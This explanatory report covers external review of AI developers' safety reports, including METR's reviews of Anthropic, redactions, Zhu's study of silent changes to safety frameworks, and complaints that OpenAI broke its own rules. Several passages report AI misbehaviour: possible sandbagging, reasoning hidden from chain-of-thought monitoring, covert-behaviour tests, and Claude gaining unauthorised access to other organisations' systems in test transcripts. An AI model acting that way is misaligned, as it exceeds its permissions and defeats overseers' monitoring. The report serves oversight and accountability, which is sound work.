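Anthropic tried out the process in 2025, before its policy included Risk Reports. It had written a pilot report arguing that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic made the general claims that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that take more than tens of minutes, could not reliably hide its reasoning during such tasks, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

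For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), a small team read both the redacted and unredacted versions of Anthropic's report. The team also read a draft critique by Anthropic's own stress-testing staff, samples of raw data from behavioural tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to rule out dangerous levels of autonomy. It then questioned Anthropic employees in writing and on calls.

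The redactions were small and removed details of how Anthropic filters training data, trains its models and changes them between generations, as well as the status of some internal research. Anthropic marked each redaction where it occurred, which METR valued because it assured readers that nothing was missing elsewhere in the report.

Anthropic (2025) said it had removed text that would increase the risk of misuse, and commercially sensitive text with too little public benefit to justify publication. METR agreed with both reasons. It thought the missing details would plausibly help competitors, and that publishing any of them would do little for transparency or safety, or might do harm.

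#### The missing estimate of effective compute

METR found only two redactions material to its assessment: an estimate of how much "effective compute" had increased in training Opus 4, and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. Effective compute is the amount of computation that a fixed set of algorithms would have needed to reach the same performance. It therefore rises when a company uses more computing power or finds better algorithms. In an example from Anthropic's policy, using three times as much computation and algorithms three times as efficient increases effective compute ninefold.

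This estimate helps a reader decide how much to trust the tests. If Opus 4 was a modest step up from Claude Sonnet 3.7, a well-known earlier model, it probably wouldn't have dramatic new abilities that the tests had missed. The same test results would be less reassuring if the step were very large. The details about Opus 4.1 mattered for a similar reason, since Anthropic had to show that an argument mostly about Opus 4 also applied to its successor.

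The same number could be valuable to a competitor. If a rival estimated that Anthropic had tripled its computation, and then learned that effective compute had risen ninefold, it could infer that Anthropic's methods had become three times as efficient. It would then know what efficiency gain to aim for.

METR recommended that Anthropic summarise the missing information. Readers of the final public report can see that METR received an estimate, but not the number. METR considered this appropriate, so it judged the same redaction both justified and material. Anthropic explained some of the method behind the estimate, but METR could not verify it directly. The public therefore had to rely on METR's judgement, which depended on trusting Anthropic's estimate.

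#### The unpublished checklist

METR also asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist" of assumptions on which the safety argument depended. For example, Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm that no training had quietly weakened an ability the tests were meant to measure, and that nobody had seen the model underperform on purpose. METR published the checklist but could not publish the answers. Readers can see which assumptions METR considered important, but mostly cannot tell whether they held.

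METR did disclose that Anthropic changed one answer. Anthropic first said that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Such pressure matters because a model penalised for alarming reasoning during training may learn to leave it out, which would make the reasoning less useful for monitoring. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report and later published information about this in another model's system card.

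This correction was probably more useful to readers than any of the redacted passages. Restoring all of those passages would not have produced it, because Anthropic found the evidence only after METR asked its question.

METR tried to test the other answers by interviewing employees who had not seen the company's responses. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them privately, but METR had completed only one interview by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, though a single interview is a weak check on a long list of technical claims.

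METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might carry out simple misaligned reasoning "instinctively", without writing it down. Anthropic fixed many other problems during the review. An earlier version of METR's text listed 17 minor and six significant issues, while the published version lists nine minor and three significant.

### Five cuts in the report on Claude Opus 4.6

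Anthropic's next sabotage report had five redactions, each with a footnote giving the reason. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, from March 2026, found all five reasonable but raised minor objections to two of the labels. Anthropic had labelled four redactions "intellectual property protection". One of them contained no intellectual property, though METR accepted that it was commercially sensitive. Anthropic had made the fifth redaction for public safety, and METR would have added "operational security" to that label.

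The labels matter because outsiders have nothing else by which to judge a redaction. In a document that SB 53 requires, the difference between "commercially sensitive" and "trade secret" could also matter legally, since commercially sensitive information is not always a trade secret.

METR judged that publishing the five passages would harm Anthropic and would not significantly improve the public's understanding of the risk. It thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little harm to itself. The redacted text did not greatly affect METR's conclusions.

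Anthropic's private answers to more than two dozen questions affected the review in more places. They never appeared in the safety report, so Anthropic had nothing to redact, and METR did not assess whether it should have included them. METR did mention some of them in its review, including a few that outsiders would otherwise not have known:

- Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for incentives to seek power, but the scan had failed on 4% of them. A basic human check of those tasks reassured METR.
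- A test of covert behaviour had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. METR became slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried about undetected errors in other experiments.
- Anthropic shared details of how scale and training had changed since Claude Opus 4.5. It had argued that the two models were similar enough for the older one's record to be reassuring. After seeing these details and its own test results, METR thought the changes were plausibly too large for strong reassurance.

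Secret details about training supported Anthropic's argument in the effective-compute case in 2025, but similar details weakened part of its argument in the Opus 4.5 comparison in 2026. Readers therefore can't assume that technical details missing from a safety report would favour the company.

Anthropic's check of the review led to only one edit, which also concerned that comparison. METR reworded a minor issue to reveal less about the changes in scale and training. It disclosed the rewording and said that none of its major conclusions depended on the missing information. Readers can still see that METR disagreed, but not how large the changes in scale and training were.

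Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, but it let METR say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way. This made it easier for outsiders to notice if the verdict was suppressed.

METR published two versions of its review, one of the original report and one that accounted for Anthropic's revisions. It removed two significant and six minor issues from the second version. METR recommends the first, which shows what an outsider found before the company could respond. In both, METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without major incidents.

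### A weak argument with nothing to redact

METR's most critical review that spring covered a section with no redactions to assess. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* accepted this conclusion but found the evidence presented for it inadequate. METR drew on the five redacted passages it had seen for its March review, but those were from the earlier sabotage report.

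Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees because most of its autonomy tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

The lowest answer available in the survey was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen that answer and Anthropic could have described the result in the same way, even though a 40% chance would not support a claim of very low risk.

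Five employees had initially chosen a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them individually, and METR worried that these conversations might push people towards safer-sounding answers, although it saw no sign of strong pressure. One of the five never directly answered the question afterwards, so the accurate result was that 15 employees put the chance below 50% and one did not answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

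METR also criticised the survey's wording. One table asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months, which could encourage respondents to underestimate the model. METR was already sceptical of such surveys because its own experiments on AI and programming had shown that people are poor judges of how AI affects their work.

Anthropic had argued that a model that cannot fully automate research poses little risk of this kind. METR's broadest objection was that AI could dramatically speed up research while humans still chose its direction. A careful reader could have raised this objection from the public report alone.

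The main weakness was in the argument, and publishing more evidence would not have fixed it. The additional private evidence made METR somewhat more confident that the risk was low, but it still needed evidence from outside the company, including METR's own tests and the absence of credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any dangerous field of research. Given only the evidence in the original report, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion.

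Part of the weakness was hidden from public readers. Anthropic gave METR the survey questions privately, so the public could see the reassuring result but not what the lowest answer meant. Anthropic had summarised the survey rather than redacting it, and METR did not review whether leaving out the details was appropriate. A report can therefore do well on all four redaction questions and still fail to support its conclusion.

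### One public report on four companies

METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, examines the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI might intentionally cause harm. METR looked at what harm the agents could do, why they might try, and whether they would have the opportunity. The companies let METR test internal models, read those models' reasoning and review non-public evidence about how they control their agents.

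METR and the four companies agreed on the terms in advance. Neal & Leroy, the law firm that advised METR on the project and its agreements, describes a private report for each company and a public report of more than 300 pages on all four. The companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to METR's announcement, reposted by Backlist as *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

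Requiring approval is stricter than allowing redaction because evidence stays secret until the company clears it, rather than becoming public unless the company removes it. A cautious company can clear very little. Uncleared evidence also leaves no visible gap in the text, so readers won't know it is missing unless METR points it out.

The public also had no access to the four private reports. These would probably have been the most useful documents for comparing the companies, since each applied METR's analysis to a single developer. An industry-wide summary puts less pressure on a developer with poor controls, because readers may not be able to tell which of the four companies a criticism is about.

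In exchange, METR got access to four competitors at once, including Meta, which has not signed the EU's Code of Practice. A company would have had more reason to refuse if its rivals were not taking part. METR (2026) adds that one of its researchers spent weeks working inside Anthropic with access to internal systems, far more access than a reader of documents normally gets.

### More access and more redaction

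Anthropic extended that kind of access to a METR team in October. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" so that outsiders could understand the company's systems about as well as the company does. Anthropic did not publish the information itself, citing the usual concerns about malicious users and commercially sensitive facts about computing and training. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) reported that six METR staff would have nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic could not veto publication of their risk analyses.

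*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), the last review under the old terms, appeared five days later. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the August report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither.

The first results of the deeper access came on November 5 and were much more heavily redacted. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for reaching them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

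This reason is hard to dismiss, because a detailed account of how AI accelerates research is partly a guide to doing it, and a rival that followed it might also reach dangerous abilities sooner. In the invented Larch example, the developer could hide a toxin's name and still show how close the result was. With research acceleration, the sensitive facts seem to be largely the same as the important ones, so careful editing can preserve less of the evidence.

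METR had negotiated the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing text. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. METR also warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Other experts, who could not see the evidence, might have interpreted it differently.

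#### Just below a factor of two

A second document from the same day, Anthropic's August Risk Report, shows how a true public statement can hide a close result. The public version said that AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

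METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". A reader of the public version would reasonably think Anthropic was confident the figure was below two, when it was unsure.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's policy requires external review only if the company concludes that a model has crossed its threshold for automating research, so the company's judgement of a close result can also decide whether it has to consult an outsider. METR was reviewing the report anyway, and the public learned from its review how close the result was.

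#### An incident that Anthropic cut entirely

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also contains a review by one of the models it covers. Anthropic gave an instance of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. The Next Web reported that the review took 24 minutes. The model called the section on misalignment candid overall, but objected that Anthropic had completely removed one of the most informative incidents about the model's behaviour. It argued that Anthropic could have published a less specific account.

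Anthropic published this criticism and called it fair, but kept the redaction. An AI model's quick review of its own developer is not independent evidence, a conflict of interest noted in the review. Still, the objection is specific enough for a human reviewer with the full text to check. It also suggests a useful question to add to Anthropic's four, which is whether the company could have replaced the redaction with a safe summary.

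### The limits of review by invitation

Everything METR learned from these companies depended on their cooperation. Anthropic can change its voluntary review rules, so they are less secure than the yearly audits Illinois will require from 2028. GovAI welcomes Risk Reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. External review reduces that reliance only where the reviewer can check facts independently, and METR could not independently check the effective-compute estimate.

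A reviewer that wants to be invited back also has a reason to soften its criticism. Anthropic's policy tries to address this by excluding reviewers with a financial interest in the company and those whose success depends entirely on AI developers continuing to work with them. METR's record is encouraging, because Anthropic gave it more access in October after it called the company's evidence inadequate in May. But this shows only how one company reacted to criticism, and reviewers that other companies never invite have no record to examine.

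There are also too few reviewers to cover every subject. METR did not review the chemical and biological weapons sections of the February Risk Report, and it acknowledges that it lacks expertise in those areas. Anthropic later discovered that, for 11 months, its filters against biological weapons had not been running on the platforms that contractors used to rate its models, and it raised its assessment of the February risk from very low to low. METR might well have missed this even if it had reviewed those sections, because Anthropic did not know about the problem when it wrote the report.

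Anthropic is now also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and is in early discussions with Hugging Face. The extra reviewers would help less if each read only its own section, since a mistake may show only when someone compares two sections.

Preparing raw material for outside reviewers can expose mistakes before the reviewers have read any of it. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents, found by scanning about 141,000 test transcripts, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic noticed a set that the scan had missed and found a fourth incident in it, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. METR had therefore lacked relevant evidence when it assessed that model's sabotage risk in March, because Anthropic had not yet found the incident,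 not because anyone had redacted it.

Reviewers also depend on employees who feel free to talk to them. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026) that the company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns or speaking out.

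The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak says that the company objected to how Korbak had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals was discouraging open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders cannot settle this dispute without knowing what the researchers shared and what permission they had. OpenAI may be right about its rules, and a company that could not enforce confidentiality would be reluctant to let any evaluator in. Even so, the dismissals could make reviews less reliable. In 2025, METR relied on volunteers to check whether Anthropic's official answers matched what its staff believed. Employees who think a conversation with an evaluator could get them fired are less likely to volunteer, and those who do may repeat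 the official answer. A developer could reduce this fear by agreeing in writing with the evaluator, before the review starts, on which subjects employees may discuss without asking for permission.

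## What published documents leave out without saying so

METR could judge Anthropic's redactions because Anthropic had marked them. The frameworks that developers publish under California's SB 53 seem to contain very few marked redactions. For *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version of twelve developers' safety frameworks. The paper mentions no marked redactions, but it was a study of changes between versions and did not look for redactions. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' safety policies, has complained about vague wording, missing results and broken promises, but apparently not about redactions.

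The wording of the frameworks suggests that developers have mostly avoided writing anything they would need to redact, so a document with few redactions may still leave out information a reader needs.

### Wording too general to redact

In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic planned security audits that it expected to include independent checks of its threat modelling, a sample-based audit of whether its controls worked, and regular tests by well-known outside experts. It dropped this passage in February 2026. The closest remaining text that Zhu found is in the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic publishes to comply with SB 53. Anthropic writes there that its security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed", and names some kinds of test, but doesn't state how often they happen or who runs them. This text contains nothing useful to a thief,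 so Anthropic has no reason to redact it, but readers can also learn very little from it about whether the model weights are safe.

Some thresholds also no longer include numbers. Google DeepMind used to define one danger level as AI progress accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", from its 2020–2024 rate. In September 2025, it replaced this with "substantially accelerating from historical rates". An outsider could have argued that a model had doubled the rate of progress, but disputing a company's view of what counts as substantial is much harder.

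xAI went further. In December 2025, its framework allowed it to deploy a model only if the model was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. In June 2026, xAI replaced this with a promise to apply acceptance criteria with a "margin of security" to each risk.

The table shows what six developers wrote or changed in their recent frameworks. The details come from the texts Zhu collected, except those on OpenAI's risk tiers, which come from Forlini's *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026).

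| Developer | Latest framework | Example of its content | How the developer explained its latest revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework, July 2026 | Security controls "regularly tested" | Changelog, but earlier texts withdrawn |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 | Threshold for accelerating research lost its number in the previous version | Six-item changelog |
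| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, April 2026 | High-risk models may be released if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate | Seven-item changelog |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, February 2026 | The company discusses improvements at least every 12 months, previously every six | Six-item changelog |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Three risk tiers in each of four categories | First version |
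| xAI | Frontier AI framework, June 2026 | Unspecified "margin of security" | None |

SB 53 makes vague wording easier than redaction, because developers have to explain what they redact but not what they leave vague. A marked redaction can therefore be a good sign, since it suggests that the developer wrote something specific. Anthropic's voluntary Risk Reports, for example, contain marked redactions and are much more detailed than a typical framework.

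Companies also have an innocent reason to use general wording, since a framework has to cover models that do not exist yet. Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make. Since OES cannot settle this by rule, the Attorney General or the legislature will probably decide.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on what kinds of information they disclose. Zhu summarises its findings as an initial improvement in transparency followed by a decline. The latest edition dates from 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so it is a useful baseline but cannot show whether the law has helped.

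### One framework for the law and another for everything else

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53. Anthropic wrote that this framework would cover SB 53 and other regulations, while its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what the company considers best practice. OpenAI divided its documents similarly in May 2026, when it published its Frontier Governance Framework alongside its older Preparedness Framework.

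In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an essay from the Midas Project, Gallagher criticizes Anthropic's compliance framework for being much less detailed than its voluntary policy. The framework defines risk tiers but, in Gallagher's reading, attaches no binding safeguards to them. On that reading, only Anthropic's vague promises are enforceable, because the detailed ones are in the voluntary policy. Gallagher doubts that audits would help much, because Anthropic would probably pass an audit of a framework designed to be easy to follow. The yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028 could have the same weakness.

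A company can reasonably reply that it would promise less if the state could fine it for missing every ambitious goal. Keeping two documents lets it experiment in the voluntary one. SB 53's ban on misleading statements would probably still let the Attorney General act if Anthropic falsely claimed to have followed its voluntary policy, but probably not if Anthropic openly weakened that policy.

The compliance documents also give Europeans some information that the EU's Code of Practice lets developers keep confidential. OpenAI (2026) says its Frontier Governance Framework explains how its practices match both SB 53 and the Code. Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents both cover harmful manipulation, which the Code requires and SB 53 does not. But the AI Office may hold a longer version of either framework without outsiders knowing.

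### Model Reports remain unpublished

As of early December 2026, no developer seems to have published a summary of a Model Report under that name. This is not necessarily a breach, because the Code requires summaries only in limited cases. As a result, nobody outside the AI Office can compare a summary with the full filing. A system card is the closest public substitute.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, shows how much a published document and a confidential filing might differ. Forlini reports that the card has no section on loss of control, one of the four categories in OpenAI's own framework. OpenAI has signed the Code, which requires developers to always assess loss of control, among other risks. If the company filed a complete Model Report, the AI Office should have OpenAI's reasons for accepting that risk, the test results behind them, and the conditions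 under which they would no longer hold. The public has not seen this assessment, and OpenAI did not note the omission in the system card.

Even a published summary might not help much, because OpenAI could write only that it had assessed loss of control and found the risk acceptable. Readers would at least know that an assessment existed.

### How to count a silent change

A developer can also remove a promise from a new version of a document without saying so, and anyone who reads only that version will not know the promise existed. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, tried to measure how often this happens.

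The study compares consecutive versions of a framework, one commitment at a time. A change counts as material only if it affects what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how strongly it binds, what the developer discloses, or what happens as a result. Zhu then checks whether someone who read only the developer's explanation of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

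Suppose the company behind the invented Larch model publishes a new framework with a short changelog. Five changes are material:

| Change | What the company wrote in its changelog | Zhu's category |
|---|---|---|
| Adds tests for harmful manipulation | "We now test for harmful manipulation" | Announced |
| Tests for biological risk every three months, previously six | "We test for biological risk more often" | Announced |
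| Reviews the framework every 12 months, previously six | "We adjusted our review schedule" | Partially announced |
| "We will invite outside testers" becomes "we may" | Nothing | Silent |
| The threshold of three times as many passes becomes "substantially more" | Nothing | Silent |

The silent revision rate is 60% (three out of five) if partially announced changes count as silent, as they do on Zhu's strict standard, and 40% on the lenient standard, where they don't. The strict standard is useful for cases like the review schedule, where a reader of the changelog knows that the schedule changed but might easily guess that reviews had become more frequent. Microsoft made the same change in February 2026 and described it as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations".

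### What the comparison found

The collection contains 43 framework versions from twelve developers, but only seven developers had published at least two labelled versions. Zhu followed 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. The developers had explained eight of those revisions, which contained 392 material changes. On the strict standard, which required the developer to make the change clear, 252 of these changes (64%) were silent. On the lenient standard, which required only a mention of the right subject, 118 (30%) were.

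| Revision | Material changes | Silent, strict | Silent, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

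xAI made the other four revisions and explained none of them. Counting their 88 material changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71%. On the other hand, the 64% leaves out five revisions for which Anthropic published a redline, a copy of the text with every edit marked. Zhu treats these five revisions as having no silent changes.

Some of the unannounced changes matter a great deal to outside scrutiny. In the Beta version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" to deepen the testing of its models. Version 2, from April 2025, kept only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation. OpenAI's changelog lists twelve changes but not this one. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, committed it to pausing training or delaying the release of models if its safety measures fell behind. Version 2.0 replaced this with a promise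 to "act promptly to reduce interim risk", and Zhu found no mention of the replacement in Anthropic's account of the changes.

Developers sometimes plainly announce even a major weakening of their safety rules. Meta wrote in its changelog that its response to a high-risk model had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", so critics who dislike the new rule can at least find it.

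Developers can explain a revision at length and still leave out many of its changes. Anthropic wrote about 14,000 words on version 3.0, including a detailed explanation of why it had given up the promise to pause on its own. Yet Zhu counted 58 of that revision's 86 material changes as silent on the strict standard, including 27 that Anthropic never mentioned. Across the eight revisions, the silent rate was lower when developers listed more separate items, but was much less closely related to how many words they wrote. Eight revisions are too few to establish either pattern firmly.

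Developers also replaced nine files without giving them a new version number. Most of these edits were trivial, such as correcting a name. But when Meta replaced version 1.1 of its framework in March 2025, it deleted wording that applied the framework to models that merely match the current frontier. Because both files are labeled version 1.1, a citation that gives only the version number could refer to either set of rules.

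#### Which way the commitments moved

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The 75% is a share of those changes, not of the frameworks' content. Developers also added 173 new commitments, including 57 that Meta added in one revision. If additions are counted as material changes, the 230 make up about 48% of the total. These counts don't show whether a framework became weaker or stronger overall, because a new promise to write a report does not make up for a lost promise to stop a release.

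Weakenings were also harder to spot than strengthenings. On the strict standard, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Most of this difference comes from partial announcements, which mention the subject without making the change clear. These accounted for 37% of weakenings and 22% of strengthenings. Developers failed to mention the subject at all for 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings. They seem about as willing to mention a subject when they have loosened a rule as when they have tightened one, but they are less likely to make the change clear.

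Zhu considers two explanations from the study of organisations. The first is that people writing a changelog may summarise a revision's main themes and overlook individual commitments. That would explain the gaps, but not why weakenings are less visible. The second is that organisations may present what looks good to outsiders and say less about the rest. Zhu does not claim that anyone hid a change on purpose. Staff may simply write most about the new measures they are proud of.

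SB 53's duty to justify material changes has not obviously helped. The strict rate was 60% in the three revisions completed before the law took effect and 67% in the five after. These groups are too small to show that the law made anything worse.

#### How reliable the numbers are

Only Zhu and AI models coded the changes. A Claude model helped with the first pass under Zhu's written rules. Zhu then decided 244 of the 710 rows individually and accepted the other 466 after checking a sample of 45, which led to one correction. The model later repeated the whole task three times without seeing the earlier codes. Zhu re-examined the 249 rows where any of these runs disagreed, and fresh copies of the model coded those rows again. Two other Claude models coded a separate sample of 50.

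These checks show that AI models can apply the rules fairly consistently, but they don't show that a second expert would agree. Zhu also wrote the rules and settled the disputes while knowing the hoped-for findings. All the AI coders came from Anthropic, one of the companies under study. Nothing suggests they favoured it, but repeating the work with another company's model would be an easy check.

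The coders agreed well on which changes were material, but much less on whether the developer had announced them. On the second question, the two additional models scored 0.59 and 0.60 against Zhu's codes, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Both scores are below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were about whether to code a change as announced or partially announced.

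The lenient rate is especially sensitive to these judgements. It fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed rows, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The results also depend on how finely the text is divided. If a whole section counts as announced whenever the developer announced any change in it, the strict rate falls to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

The 75% figure also depends on a coding rule. When a commitment became stronger in one way and weaker in another, Zhu counted it as weakened. Without those mixed cases, the share is 70%. Zhu did not compare AI developers with other industries, so the study cannot show whether they are unusually bad at explaining their revisions.

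A reader who relies on a typical changelog will therefore likely miss many changes to individual promises. The exact percentages are less reliable than this conclusion. Zhu has published the documents, codes and quotations behind them, so a developer that disputes an example can point to the text.

### A changelog without the texts it describes

Zhu could compare those versions because copies still existed, but three of the four versions of Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework were not available. Anthropic hosts the document on a gated portal, and Zhu found that it had withdrawn the earlier versions while keeping a changelog that describes all four.

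- Version 1, from December 19, 2025, was the original.
- In version 1.1, from March 2, 2026, Anthropic revised the risk tiers in all four categories "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments", and introduced early tiers for harmful manipulation.
- In version 1.2, from June 8, it revised the thresholds for automated research and for novel chemical and biological weapons.
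- In version 2, from July 24, it revised the automated research threshold again to match version 3.4 of its voluntary policy.

This tells a reader that Anthropic changed every set of risk tiers within three months, but not whether it made them stricter or looser. The entry for version 1.1 gives a reason, which may well satisfy SB 53's requirement to justify a material change. The last entry suggests what the missing texts might show. In July, Anthropic had clarified its voluntary threshold in a way that made compulsory external review less likely. If it made the same clarification in the compliance framework, it may have narrowed a threshold that the state can enforce. Nobody can confirm this without a saved copy of version 1.2.

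By contrast, Anthropic lists every version of its voluntary policy since 2023 on one page, with redlines for several. The framework, which has legal force, is therefore harder to check than the voluntary policy. Anthropic had argued in December that SB 53 would ensure that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly", but the law does not expressly require old versions of a framework to stay online. The withdrawal may have an ordinary explanation, such as a portal that shows only current compliance documents. Anthropic could restore the three files with almost no effort.

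### Should developers have to list every change?

Zhu proposes that developers list each material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text. The EU's Code already requires a changelog explaining how and why a framework has changed, and SB 53 requires a justification, but developers can meet both requirements by describing broad themes.

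Unlike most ideas for greater transparency, publishing a list of differences between two versions of a public framework would reveal almost nothing new to competitors or attackers, because both versions are already public. The list should also take little work, since the staff who revised the document know what they changed.

It is less clear how a developer would decide which changes are material. A company could leave out an awkward change by calling it a clarification, and the state would need to judge whether that was reasonable. People can also dispute whether a change strengthens or weakens a commitment. Zhu found 54 changes that made a commitment stronger in one respect and weaker in another.

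Zhu suggests that a redline would automatically satisfy the proposed duty, but the study's own evidence casts doubt on this. Zhu closely examined one redlined revision, from version 3.0 to 3.1 of Anthropic's policy. The redline marked all five material changes, including two that readers of Anthropic's other explanations would have missed. But Anthropic never stated the direction of those two changes, which the duty would require. A written list would help most for a complete rewrite such as version 3.0, where a redline works badly because it would mark nearly every line.

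A simpler first step would be to require developers to keep every past version online, with its dates, so that outsiders could compare them. The Midas Project already logs unannounced edits to companies' policies, and Zhu's study shows that AI models can do much of the comparison cheaply. The AI Office receives every framework update from signatories and could already calculate each one's silent revision rate. But if comparisons were left to outsiders, a developer could avoid stating in its own words that it had weakened a promise, and an investor or a court could later hold it to such a statement. The best rule would therefore require developers to publish their own list of changes as well as the archive.

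A duty to list changes would not show whether a developer keeps its promises. It might also encourage vaguer promises, because a company rarely needs to revise a promise that commits it to very little.

### Complaints that developers broke their own rules

The first public allegation that a developer had broken its own framework, and therefore SB 53, came within six weeks of the law taking effect. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported the Midas Project's claim that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk, which the Midas Project said should have triggered protections against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

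OpenAI replied that these protections were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. But it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this kind of independence and relied on indirect tests and expert judgement. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's system card. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, disagreed that the wording was ambiguous.

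This dispute shows how a company could change a rule in a way that Zhu's method would miss. OpenAI left the framework unedited before the release and published its interpretation in a different document, alongside the model the rule applied to. The interpretation may be right, but an enforceable promise is weak if the company can clarify it as soon as it becomes inconvenient.

The Midas Project's second allegation, made in September, is harder to explain as a matter of wording. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI committed to assessing each new model in four categories and assigning a risk tier in each. Forlini reports that OpenAI published no tiers for its next three major releases, the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI did publish results under its Preparedness Framework, including a "critical" cybersecurity rating for Astra, but the Midas Project points out that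 this framework does not assess loss of control.

OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" it complied with SB 53. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer framework as an explanation of how its practices match legal requirements. This doesn't explain the missing tiers. If OpenAI assigned them internally but left them out of its system cards, the cards may not adequately summarise its risk assessments. If it never assigned them, it seems to have broken its own framework. Outsiders can't tell which happened, because nothing in the published documents marks the omission.

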